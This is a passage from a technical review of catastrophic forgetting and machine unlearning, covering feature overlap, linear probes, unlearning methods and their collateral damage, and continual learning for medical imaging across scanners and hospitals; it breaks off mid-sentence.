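Forgetting does not peak at intermediate similarity in every experiment. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained simulated electrical circuits with adjustable resistors and gradually changed the second task from a copy of the first to its exact reverse. Forgetting increased as the second task approached the full reversal, which caused much more forgetting than a task halfway between the two. These tasks ranged from identical to opposite, whereas those in the photograph experiments ranged from identical to unrelated.

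Masip and colleagues varied the two properties independently in an artificial model with 80 known features and only 20 dimensions to store them in. One setting controlled how many features were active in both tasks. The other controlled whether a shared feature pointed to the same output in both, to opposite outputs, or to nothing in particular in the new task. When the tasks shared no features, forgetting was close to zero at every level of agreement. When they shared all of them, the loss of performance on old tasks was:

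| What shared features indicate in the new task | Loss on old tasks |
|---|---|
| The same output as before | 21% |
| Nothing relevant | 36% |
| The opposite output | 33% |

Conflict between labels does not explain the high loss for irrelevant features. In a chest model, such a feature might be heart size, which is visible in new images even if the new label concerns only the lungs. The new training does not reward the network for preserving that feature. The difference between 33% and 36% is small, however, so the evidence that irrelevance causes more forgetting than conflict is weaker than the evidence that agreement reduces forgetting.

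Some forgetting remained even when the tasks agreed completely, because the new training strengthened the shared features. The old output weights had been fitted to weaker features, so they now produced outputs on the wrong scale. In deeper models, some forgetting occurred even when the tasks shared no features, apparently for a similar reason. Separate features therefore protect a deep network less than the frozen-feature model implies.

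*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* describes an experiment that separated the effect of overlap from that of the amount of new learning. The experiment trained a language model on which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had names that combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. Training on a million new facts about places with realistic names reduced the model's accuracy on facts it already knew by 39 percentage points, whereas the random identifiers caused little forgetting.

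The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing parts of the invented names with random characters. Before training, they measured how similar each kind was to real city names in the model's internal representations. They then taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
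| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence that overlap can cause forgetting when the amount and type of training stay the same, but it applies only partly to images. An invented place's name had nothing to do with its country, so overlap had little chance to be useful. Two similar X-rays often have the same diagnosis, in which case learning from one can help with the other. Varying overlap is also harder with images, because making an image less like others usually changes what it shows.

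### Strong and weak features

Overlap may also damage some features more than others. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, using synthetic data whose features were all known in advance. A fixed random network turned combinations of 50 features into signals of 2,000 numbers, and a fixed rule assigned each combination to one of 25 classes. A second network learned to classify the signals, one task at a time, while replaying some old examples. It had to compress each signal into nine numbers in one version and five in another. This forced superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

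To see how the network stored a feature, the researchers fed it a signal that contained only that feature and recorded the resulting vector, w. They then calculated two quantities:

- **Representation strength** is the length of the feature's vector, R(i) = ‖wᵢ‖.
- **Superposition strength** measures how far the other features extend along the same direction, S(i) = Σ (wⱼ · wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖)², where the sum covers every feature j except i.

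Suppose the network stores one feature as (2, 0) and two others as (3, 4) and (0, 5). The first feature has a representation strength of 2. The other two extend 3 and 0 units along its direction, so its superposition strength is 3² + 0² = 9.

Wasilewski and colleagues then fitted an equation for how quickly a feature gained or lost strength. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost the most strength. Overlap did less harm to stronger features, and among the strongest it sometimes coincided with slight gains. Features were also more fragile soon after the network learned them. The exact equation varied between runs, but overlap consistently harmed weak features.

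Every feature in the experiment was equally common, so it did not test whether rare diseases are at particular risk. The results might suggest that they are, since a network sees few examples of them from which to build strong features. The experiment also used separate features for each task, so overlap arose only from the way the network stored them. The researchers measured feature strength instead of accuracy, and a weaker feature does not always lead to a wrong answer.

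### Features or classifier

Researchers disagree about how much forgetting happens in the features themselves and how much in the final classifier, the layer that turns features into a label. If the features survive, refitting the classifier on some labelled old images could restore performance. If they do not, the network has to learn them again. The usual way to tell the difference is a linear probe:

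1. Freeze the network after it has trained on the new data.
2. Run labelled old images through it and record their features.
3. Train a new linear classifier on those features.
4. Test this classifier on other old images, and compare its accuracy with that of the network's own output.

If the probe classifies the old classes accurately but the network's own output does not, the features still separate those classes. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and a drop in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting.

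Ramasesh and colleagues ran a version of this test on CIFAR-10. They also probed an untrained network to check how well a new classifier could perform with random features.

| Accuracy on the first task (%) | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After the second task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Probe after the second task | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
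| Probe on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The probe recovered nearly all the lost accuracy in two of the networks and most of it in the third. However, it could use activity from layers throughout the network, and after forgetting it relied more on the earlier ones. So the information survived somewhere in the network, but not necessarily in the last layer, where the classifier could use it.

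In 2022, Davari and colleagues used probes to argue that a network forgets its features much less than its accuracy suggests. According to *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), Hess and colleagues replied in 2024 that even apparently mild feature forgetting makes continual learning less effective. They reached this conclusion by comparing the probe results with those of an ensemble, a group of networks used together.

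A probe's accuracy can also be misleading, because some of it may come from the labelled images used to train the probe and not from anything the network retained. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) therefore combines probes with other evidence, including an experiment that resets the classifier and measures how much performance returns.

Recent studies of individual features suggest that both sides are partly right. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and its accuracy on the first set fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into simpler features, to see which old features had become inactive. They then fitted a linear map from the new feature space back to the old one. Many missing features reappeared, and none had become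 completely undetectable. However, the map restored all the lost accuracy only in a network trained with distillation. In a ten-task sequence with ordinary training, it recovered less as the tasks accumulated.

In Masip and colleagues' artificial model, performance fell by 26% when tasks shared half their features and agreement was at its middle setting, but probe accuracy, measured with a new linear classifier, fell by only 12%. When the tasks shared every feature but contradicted each other, probe accuracy fell by 16%. The features had become stronger, but the new training had rearranged them in ways that the new classifier could not fully undo.

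They also followed features in a small vision transformer, a common type of image network, as it learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. When each pair of classes had its own output layer, the important old features mainly faded, and their overlap with other features changed little. New classifiers built from the faded features restored accuracy for the first pair but helped the others very little. When all the classes shared one output layer, the features faded less and overlapped more. This suggests that overlap matters more when a model has to choose from a growing list of labels, though the experiment was small and its method for identifying features is approximate.

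Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the balance between deep and shallow forgetting depends on the training method and the type of task. Replaying a small number of old images was enough to preserve the features, but keeping the classifier accurate took far more. Many boundaries can perfectly separate a handful of stored images, and many of those boundaries misclassify other images from the same classes. The gap between deep and shallow forgetting closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data.

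Networks pretrained on a large photograph collection showed almost no deep forgetting, which is encouraging for hospitals that start from a pretrained model. Deep forgetting was high in the domain-incremental test, where the labels stay the same across tasks. But the images in that test changed more than they would with a new scanner, because each label covered a different class of photographs in every task.

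In their experiments without replay, the average features of old classes were soon almost at right angles to the directions that separated the current classes. The same was true of classes the network had never seen. Forgetting can therefore cause low overlap when overlap is measured after training. A study that uses overlap to predict forgetting needs to measure it before the new training begins, as the language-model experiment did.

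## Experiments that vary overlap between removed and retained data

Shen and colleagues' claim is about removing data, whereas the experiments in the previous section trained networks on one task after another. Those results may not carry over, because a removal method can take away too much or too little. A fair test of the claim therefore has to measure both how much each method removes and how much damage it does. The experiments in this section do this with everyday photographs, faces and text.

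### Scores for overlap and removal

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured overlap with an Entanglement Score. It uses the original model's feature vectors from the layer just before the classifier:

ES = [V(R) + V(F)] / [½ × (‖m(R) − m‖² + ‖m(F) − m‖²)]

Here R is the retain set and F is the forget set. Their average feature vectors are m(R) and m(F), and m is the average over all the training data. V is the average squared distance of a set's feature vectors from their average. The score is high when the two sets are spread out and their averages are close together.

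Suppose there is only one feature, with values of 0 and 2 for the retained images and 4 and 6 for the forgotten ones. The averages are 1 and 5, the overall average is 3, and each set has a V of 1. The score is (1 + 1) / [½ × (4 + 4)] = 0.5. If the forgotten values move to 2 and 4, their average falls to 3 and the overall average to 2, so the score rises to (1 + 1) / [½ × (1 + 1)] = 2.

The score can be misleading because it depends only on centres and spreads. If the forgotten values were −9 and 11, both sets would have an average of 1 and the score would be infinite, even though no forgotten value is near a retained one.

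To judge a removal, Zhao and colleagues used a "tug-of-war" score, which compares the model's accuracy with that of the retrained reference on three sets of images:

ToW = (1 − gap on forget set) × (1 − gap on retain set) × (1 − gap on test set)

Each gap is the absolute difference between the two models' accuracies, so a model that matches the reference on all three sets scores 1. In one experiment, the gaps were 3.99, 1.63 and 3.89 percentage points, so the score was 0.960 × 0.984 × 0.961 = 0.908. Collateral loss lowers the score, as does removing too much or too little.

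### Choosing which images to remove

Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images each. They ranked the training images by how far their feature vectors were from the overall average and used the farthest ones as the low-overlap set. The medium- and high-overlap sets came from parts of the ranking closer to the centre. They then tested eight removal methods, including these five:

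- **Fine-tuning** continues training on the retained images and relies on catastrophic forgetting to erase the others.
- **NegGrad+** adds gradient ascent on the forget set to this training.
- **SCRUB** trains the model to match the original model's outputs on retained images and to depart from them on forgotten ones.
- **Random labelling** trains the model to give forgotten images randomly chosen labels.
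- **SalUn** also assigns new labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

| | Low overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement Score | 310 | 1,077 | 1,612 |
| Reference's accuracy on forget set (%) | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.3 |
| Tug-of-war: no removal | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Tug-of-war: fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| Tug-of-war: NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
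| Tug-of-war: SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| Tug-of-war: SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Tug-of-war: random labelling | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method scored lower on the high-overlap set than on the low-overlap set, and the two relabelling methods scored worst. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a model learns a wrong label for a forgotten image, it also starts to give that label to retained images with similar features.

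The accuracy figures only partly support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's accuracy on retained images rose from 91.4% at low overlap to almost 100% at high overlap. Its tug-of-war score fell because it removed too much. It classified only 40.7% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the reference. The predicted damage did appear on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, where SalUn's accuracy on retained images fell from almost 100% at low overlap to 86.8% at medium and 82.4% at high overlap.

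The score also fell when the researchers removed nothing, which points to a problem with the comparison. The original model classified all the forgotten images correctly in every CIFAR-10 set, but the reference did much worse on the high-overlap set than on the others, so a method had to remove more to match the reference there. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the reference's accuracy on the forget set was 92.2% at low overlap and 37.8% at high overlap. In the earlier example of two tasks in a plane, damage increased with both overlap and the amount removed. In these experiments, overlap and the amount to be removed increased together.

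Choosing images by their distance from the centre probably caused this. An image's memorisation score is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when that image is left out. The average score was 0.084 in the low-overlap set, 0.134 in the medium one and 0.390 in the high one. The model more often had to train on an image to classify it correctly if the image was near the centre.

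Zhao and colleagues also built forget sets according to how strongly the model had memorised the images, and the results suggest that memorisation matters more than the Entanglement Score. The least memorised set had an Entanglement Score of 21,134, about 13 times that of the high-overlap set. Yet SCRUB scored 0.988 on it, compared with 0.920 on the high-overlap set, and leaving the model unchanged also scored 0.988. Heavy overlap is harmless when a retrained model would classify the forgotten images correctly anyway, because there is little to remove.

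Sorting a mixed forget set by memorisation and treating each group differently also improved removal. The researchers left the least memorised images alone, used fine-tuning for the middle group and SalUn for the most memorised. This approach scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best of four methods applied to the whole set at once.

### Damage to closely related classes

An average over all retained images can hide severe damage to a few of them, so Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, separately measured the damage to retained images closely related to the forget set. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into the dataset's 20 broad groups. They then removed the "aquarium fish" class from the fish group and compared the four other fish classes with the 95 classes outside the group. The table gives accuracy on training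 images.

| Accuracy (%) | Aquarium fish | Four other fish classes | 95 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.99 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.5 | 72.8 | 91.3 |
| SCRUB | 4.5 | 58.7 | 82.7 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 52.3 | 86.4 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 3.6 | 98.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.0 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

Average accuracy can hide severe losses in individual classes. After unlearning with DELETE, a method based on distillation, the model could no longer recognise the other fish, but its average accuracy over all 99 retained classes was still about 94.5%.

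The damage closely tracked similarity, but the experiment also created a label conflict. All five kinds of fish shared the label "fish", so the model had to stop applying it to aquarium fish while still applying it to the other four. The retrained reference model was not forced to do this, and it classified 38.4% of the removed training images correctly because it had learned what fish look like from the other classes. Cheng and colleagues aimed for zero accuracy on these images, a goal that suits harmful content better than a patient's request for privacy.

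The amount removed does not alone determine the damage, since methods that left accuracy on aquarium fish near the reference's 38.4% differed in their accuracy on the other fish. Munba, which uses updates chosen to serve both removal and retention, left accuracy at 33.8% on aquarium fish and 92.2% on the other fish. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, left it at 37.4% and 43.8%, respectively.

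Cheng and colleagues avoid most of the damage by splitting removal into two phases:

1. The first phase raises the error on aquarium fish while holding the error on the 95 unrelated classes at its original level. An adjustable penalty grows for as long as that error stays too high.
2. The second phase retrains the model on the other four kinds of fish. Before each step, it subtracts the parts of the update that would change the error on aquarium fish or on the unrelated classes.

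The first phase showed that the fish classes were strongly linked. With only the 95 unrelated classes protected, the model kept all its accuracy on them, but its accuracy on the four other kinds of fish fell to 0.1%. Protecting the other fish from the start preserved 98.3%, but the model still recognised 7.1% of the aquarium fish.

The second phase also limits the Wasserstein-2 distance between the errors before and after retraining, because individual errors can change while their average stays the same. Suppose two images of aquarium fish each have an error of 4, and after retraining one has an error of 0 and the other 8. The average is still 4, but the model now recognises one of the fish. To calculate the distance, we sort each set of errors by size and compare them in pairs. Here it is √[((0 − 4)² + (8 − 4)²)/2] = 4, whereas it would be 0 if the errors had not changed.

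Without this safeguard, accuracy on the aquarium fish used in training rose to 18.87%. With it, accuracy stayed at zero, but test accuracy on the other fish was 78.2% instead of 87.0%. Complete removal therefore reduced accuracy on similar images, even with a method designed to prevent this.

The damage also depended on the network. In a vision transformer, SCRUB reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to 1.9% and left accuracy on the other fish at almost 100% on training images. In another experiment, on celebrity photographs, the forgotten faces differed from the closest retained ones only in apparent age or eyeglasses. Even Cheng and colleagues' method lowered test accuracy on those retained faces from 89.9% to 75.1%, and the model still classified 25.5% of the forgotten faces correctly.

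### Changing the model while keeping the data

A stronger test of the overlap claim would remove the same data by the same method from models that differ only in how much their features overlap. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this with language models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and later removed biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text.

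To separate biology from other topics, they reserved a small part of each layer for it: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then depended on the article:

- For biology articles, training changed only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the model ran with the reserved part switched off, so it learned to work without it.
- For the rest, the whole model trained normally.

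One model was trained without this procedure, and the others were trained with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The researchers compared the models' internal vectors for biology and other text, using the Entanglement Score and two other measures of separation. On all three measures, separation was greater in models trained with the procedure for longer, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

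They applied three removal methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the error on biology text, especially for words the model predicts confidently, while training the model on other text. Representation misdirection pushes the internal vectors for biology text in random directions and keeps the vectors for other text in place. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retained text while moving the weights away from their original values.

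The researchers compared the models by how much error on retained text had increased once error on biology text had risen by 0.4. With weighted gradient ascent and representation misdirection, the increase was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With weight divergence regularisation, it was about 1.3 times smaller, and the differences were within the margin of error. The pattern was not perfectly regular, as the model with 20% special training did about as well under representation misdirection as the most separated models.

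Results were less consistent for closely related topics. On articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, greater separation again reduced the damage about fourfold with weighted gradient ascent. The trend was weak with weight divergence regularisation, and there was no clear trend with representation misdirection, which did very little damage in any model.

This is the strongest evidence that overlap causes collateral loss. Differences in memorisability or subject matter between forget sets complicate Zhao and colleagues' results, but they cannot explain this outcome, because the removed articles were the same for every model.

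However, Wybitul and colleagues note that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. Most obviously, it concentrates biology knowledge in a small group of weights, which could make that knowledge easier to remove even if overlap had no effect. The experiment also had only one model at each of six levels of separation, and the models fell into two clusters, so it gives less detail about intermediate levels than it might seem to.

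The result may not apply equally to images. Biology is a broad topic with its own vocabulary, while scans from a departing hospital show the same organs and diseases as those from the hospitals that remain. A language model also predicts the next piece of text rather than assigning each article to one of a few competing classes. A comparable image experiment would train several classifiers on the same scans, vary how far they separate one hospital's features from the others', and then remove that hospital's data from each.

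### Unseen images between the two sets

Collateral loss can also affect images that a model has never seen. Peng, Tang and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial Mixup Unlearning*, give the example of a classifier that must forget cats and keep dogs. Further training on the retained dog images protects accuracy on those images. But a new image of a dog that looks somewhat like a cat may lie between the cat and dog images in feature space, where the retained images offer less protection.

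Their remedy is to train on artificial images from this region. Mixup is an established technique that makes such images by blending two real ones:

blend = λ × forgotten image + (1 − λ) × retained image

At λ = 0.25, a blend is one-quarter cat and three-quarters dog. The model learns to classify it as if the cat part were absent. For a single pair of images in the simplest setting, the training objective is

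(1 − λ) × D(dog) − λ × D(cat)

where D measures how much the model's prediction differs from each label. Reducing this value moves the prediction towards "dog" and away from "cat". Peng and colleagues also train a small second network, called a generator, to blend images in ways that make the value as high as possible. The classifier therefore practises on the blends it finds hardest. The full method also trains on the original images and can work without labels.

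The researchers removed one class from each of several datasets. The table gives test accuracy on the remaining classes for the version without labels.

| Accuracy (%) | Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 86.80 | 94.20 | 92.71 |
| Without blends | 82.15 | 91.68 | 87.60 |
| With ordinary blends | 85.42 | 92.74 | 91.33 |
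| With generated blends | 86.32 | 93.40 | 91.80 |

Blending recovered most of the lost accuracy, and ordinary blends accounted for more than half of the improvement in each case. The generator contributed less, about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points.

The method's advantage over a simpler blending method was smaller when forgotten and retained images came from the same classes. When the researchers removed an entire CIFAR-10 class, the advantage was about 4 percentage points. When they removed 40% of the training images from five classes, it was about 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs. In that second experiment, both methods were more than 2 points below the retrained reference.

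These results show that blending helps, but they do not establish where the damage occurs. Peng and colleagues support their explanation with a schematic drawing and a plot of the features after removing airplanes. In that plot, bird images, which lay near the airplanes, formed a less distinct cluster without blends. Peng and colleagues give no theorem and do not measure whether accuracy falls more for unseen images near the forget set than for those farther away. Blended images also make training more varied, which can improve accuracy on new images for reasons unrelated to removal. Even so, the explanation has influenced medical research, including a removal method discussed later.

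### Separating the two sets by direction

Other recent methods search for directions in feature space that matter for the forgotten data but not for the retained data. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) first tested whether such directions exist by trying to reconstruct both sets of features from only the main directions along which the retained features vary. The reconstruction worked about equally well for both sets in the original model, but much better for the retained data in a model retrained without certain classes.

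Their method, LOFT, looks for a similar separation in the original model. It chooses a smaller set of directions to keep by minimising

(share of forgotten variation kept)² + (share of retained variation lost)²

Suppose features vary in only two directions and the method can keep one. If 90% of the retained variation lies along the first direction and 90% of the forgotten variation along the second, keeping the first gives 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If both sets have 90% of their variation along the first direction, keeping it gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The best choice is then a diagonal direction that keeps half the variation of each set, which gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. In this second case, no direction can keep most of one set's variation and discard most of the other's.

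LOFT inserts the chosen directions as a filter between the network's features and its classifier. This leaves the rest of the network unchanged and requires extracting the features only once. But the original weights remain, so anyone with the complete model could undo the removal by taking out the filter.

Feng, Tu and colleagues (2026) also change the network's internal features in *FG-OrIU*. They argue that many earlier methods hide forgotten classes without erasing them. When they tested such methods, they could reconstruct blurred but recognisable pictures from the remaining features and recover some of the lost accuracy by retraining only the classifier.

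The method finds the main directions of the forgotten and retained classes' features in every layer. It then trains small additional weight matrices to move the forgotten features away from their old directions and keep the retained features within theirs. It restricts each update to the forgotten directions and subtracts any part that lies along the retained ones.

The plane example shows the limit of this restriction. Let the retained direction be (1, 0) and the forgotten direction (cos t, sin t). After the subtraction, an update of length 1 along the forgotten direction becomes (0, sin t), which leaves the retained output unchanged and changes the forgotten output by sin²t. This change is 1 at 90°, 1/4 at 30° and 0 at 0°. Protecting the retained data completely therefore makes removal slower as overlap increases, and impossible when the two directions coincide.

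Feng and colleagues also designed the method for a series of removal requests. After each request, they add the newly forgotten directions to those already removed and delete any overlapping directions from the protected set, so removal takes priority over protection where they conflict. If the deleted directions also help identify a retained disease, the method no longer protects them directly, although it still trains on the retained classes.

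Separating the directions of forgotten and retained data is most plausible when the forget set is an entire class. Fang and colleagues found weaker separation when they removed individual images, because forgotten and retained images may then belong to the same classes and look alike. They report that LOFT can still help, but the method has to create the separation because retraining alone produces little. Removing one patient's scans is likely to resemble this harder case. If the retrained reference gives those scans nearly the same features as other patients' scans, forcing them apart would make the model less like the reference.

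## Medical studies in which the scanner or hospital changes

When a hospital replaces a scanner, the images look different but the organs and diagnoses stay the same. The theories above predict mild forgetting if old and new images produce similar features, because the shared features should map to the same outputs. Measured losses range from less than one percentage point to more than 60, and part of the loss has a cause that those theories omit.

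### Drift in batch normalisation

A network can get worse at reading old images even if none of its weights change. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put each feature on a standard scale:

y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is the feature's value, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, γ and β are trainable weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. The network also keeps running averages of both for use after training. With a common setting, each batch moves the running mean a tenth of the way towards its own mean:

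new running mean = 0.9 × old running mean + 0.1 × batch mean

Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 on the old scanner's images and 20 on the new scanner's, with a standard deviation of 2 on both. After 10 batches of new images, the running mean has risen from 10 to 16.5, and after 50 it is almost 20. A typical old image, with a value of 10, used to normalise to 0 but now normalises to about (10 − 20)/2 = −5, far from the values that later layers were trained on.

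*A Lifelong Learning Approach to Brain MR Segmentation Across Scanners and Protocols* (Karani, Chaitanya and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early remedy, which shares a network's filters among all scanners but learns separate batch-normalisation parameters for each. The network could then adapt to a new scanner from a few labelled images without getting worse on the earlier ones. The method requires knowing which scanner produced an image, and each new scanner adds another set of parameters.

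In *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) wanted a single model for old and new images. They trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, to sort mammograms into four grades of breast density. One experiment moved from Scanner A (59,411 images) to Scanner B (32,928), and the other from a 33-institution collection (103,890 images) to a single hospital (8,603). In both experiments, plain fine-tuning significantly reduced agreement with radiologists on the original images. When the researchers kept the old running averages throughout fine-tuning and testing, the network recovered part of the loss and still learned the new images well.

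Gupta and colleagues explain the benefit with an argument about variance, in which the wrong averages distort old images a little in each layer and the distortion grows with depth. Their derivation assumes that old images still reach each layer with their original spread of values, which is doubtful once all the layers have been retrained. In their plots of the network's features for the original images, the density grades overlapped after fine-tuning with the new averages but stayed separate with the old ones. This overlap is between grades within one dataset after the damage had occurred, so it does not show that overlap between the two scanners caused the damage.

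### Elastic weight consolidation

Keeping the old averages does not stop the weights from changing, so Gupta and colleagues added elastic weight consolidation, a method that James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It makes changes costly for the weights that mattered most to the old data. The importance of each weight comes from a calculation made before the old images become unavailable:

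1. Run the old images through the trained network. For each image, calculate how quickly the log-probability of the correct label changes as the weight changes.
2. Square these rates, so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel.
3. Average the squares over the images. The result is the weight's importance, F, an estimate of its Fisher information.

Training on the new data then minimises

new-data loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

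where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three old images give rates of 2, −2 and 1 for one weight, and 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for another. Their importances are 3 and about 0.007. With λ = 1, moving the first weight by 0.5 costs 0.375, while the same move costs less than 0.001 for the second. If both datasets rely on the first weight but need different values for it, the penalty can protect the old data only by holding back the new.

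The table shows weighted kappa, which measures agreement with radiologists and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Both penalised models kept the old averages.

| | Scanner A (old) | Scanner B (new) | 33 institutions (old) | Single hospital (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best penalty strength | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Very strong penalty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

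Gupta and colleagues conclude that the combination completely prevents forgetting, but agreement on Scanner A was still 0.07 below that of joint training. The best value of λ was 0.005 for the change of scanner and 1 for the change of institution, and finding each value required tests on both old and new images. The penalty was ineffective when the network used the new scanner's running averages. This makes sense because the penalty restrains only the weights, not the running averages.

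### Segmentation across hospitals

In *Lifelong nnU-Net* (2023), González, Ranem and colleagues tested forgetting in nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that configures itself for each dataset. They used MRI scans of the prostate from four sources and of the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, from three. They merged labels so that every dataset within each group outlined the same structure. A new hospital may also bring new labels, and *FGCARL* (2026) describes this combination as underexplored for three-dimensional medical scans.

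The table gives Dice scores after the last stage of training. The Dice score is twice the number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that two outlined regions share, divided by the sum of their voxel counts. The replay column gives scores for training that mixed in 25% of the earlier cases.

| Dice score (%), in training order | Joint training | Plain fine-tuning | Elastic weight consolidation | Replay |
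|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate: UCL | 70.9 | 85.2 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| Prostate: I2CVB | 93.1 | 21.0 | 58.5 | 90.6 |
| Prostate: ISBI | 92.3 | 93.1 | 88.4 | 93.4 |
| Prostate: Decathlon | 91.9 | 91.9 | 87.8 | 91.6 |
| Hippocampus: HarP | 90.5 | 20.2 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| Hippocampus: Dryad | 94.1 | 57.2 | 86.1 | 92.1 |
| Hippocampus: Decathlon | 94.0 | 90.9 | 31.9 | 91.2 |

Plain fine-tuning severely reduced performance on I2CVB and HarP but not on ISBI. On UCL, which has only 13 cases, the fine-tuned model outperformed the jointly trained one, so joint training is not always an upper limit. Elastic weight consolidation preserved performance on HarP but did poorly on the newest hippocampus dataset, scoring only 31.9%.

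A third experiment trained models on heart scans from Siemens scanners and then on scans from Philips scanners, with 75 cases from each. After plain fine-tuning, the score for the right ventricle was 93.2% on Philips images but 64.8% on Siemens images. Elastic weight consolidation raised the Siemens score to 90.3% and lowered the Philips score to 88.9%. This result used the weakest of three penalties, and González and colleagues point out that a hospital without its old images would have had no way to choose it. Later training did not improve results on earlier datasets under any method. They conclude that a separate model for each site would have done better than all the methods tested, provided the software knows where each scan came from. *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* (Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues, 2021) describes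 a replay method designed for scanner changes that occur at unknown times.

Results for elastic weight consolidation vary widely between studies. In *SegReg*, Vaish, Ranem and colleagues (2026) repeated the sequences used by González and colleagues. Their average final score for plain fine-tuning on the prostate was 75.0%, close to the 72.8% calculated from the earlier study's figures. For elastic weight consolidation, however, they report 44.1% on the prostate, against 80.4% in the earlier study, and 85.0% on the hippocampus, against 68.7%. One benchmark result for this method is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform at another hospital.

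Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*, used the same framework to find out which layers cause forgetting. Their network learned to outline structures of the uterus on MRI and then tumours on combined PET/CT scans, so both the scanner and the labels changed. Each dataset had its own output layer. An nnU-Net compresses an image through a series of encoder blocks to a bottleneck, then expands it through matching decoder blocks. The researchers first let only the bottleneck train on the second dataset, then also let pairs of blocks around it train.

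| Trainable part | Loss on uterus MRI (Dice points) | Score on PET/CT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 0 | 28.0 |
| Plus one pair of blocks | 1.8 | 60.6 |
| Plus two pairs | 27.1 | 73.3 |
| Plus three pairs | 63.2 | 78.6 |
| Whole network | 64.0 | 86.6 |

The average change per weight was similar in every row, so the amount of change does not explain the jump in forgetting, but its location does matter. With two pairs trainable, Saqib and colleagues lowered the learning rate in blocks whose gradients were large relative to their weights, which moved most of the change to the bottleneck. Over three runs, average forgetting fell from 36.3 to 4.5 points, while the new score fell only from 74.0% to 72.4%. The method did not reduce forgetting when the whole network was trainable.

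### White blood cells from four centres

The most complete set of comparisons for classification comes from Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning*. Their models sorted cells into monocytes, eosinophils and lymphocytes. Two datasets came from blood, PBC (5,601 training images) and LMU (6,000), and two from bone marrow, MLL (15,823) and UKA (592). The centres also differed in microscopes and staining. The researchers trained on them in four orders:

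- **Order 1:** PBC, LMU, MLL, UKA (blood first)
- **Order 2:** MLL, PBC, UKA, LMU (alternating)
- **Order 3:** UKA, MLL, LMU, PBC (bone marrow first)
- **Order 4:** UKA, PBC, LMU, MLL (smallest dataset to largest)

The study compared four pretrained networks, or backbones. ResNet-50 was trained on everyday photographs. RetCCL, which has the same architecture, and two larger transformer networks, CTransPath and UNI, were trained on pathology images. The backbones stayed frozen, and only five added layers were trained to classify the cells.

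Their method replays artificial feature vectors instead of stored images:

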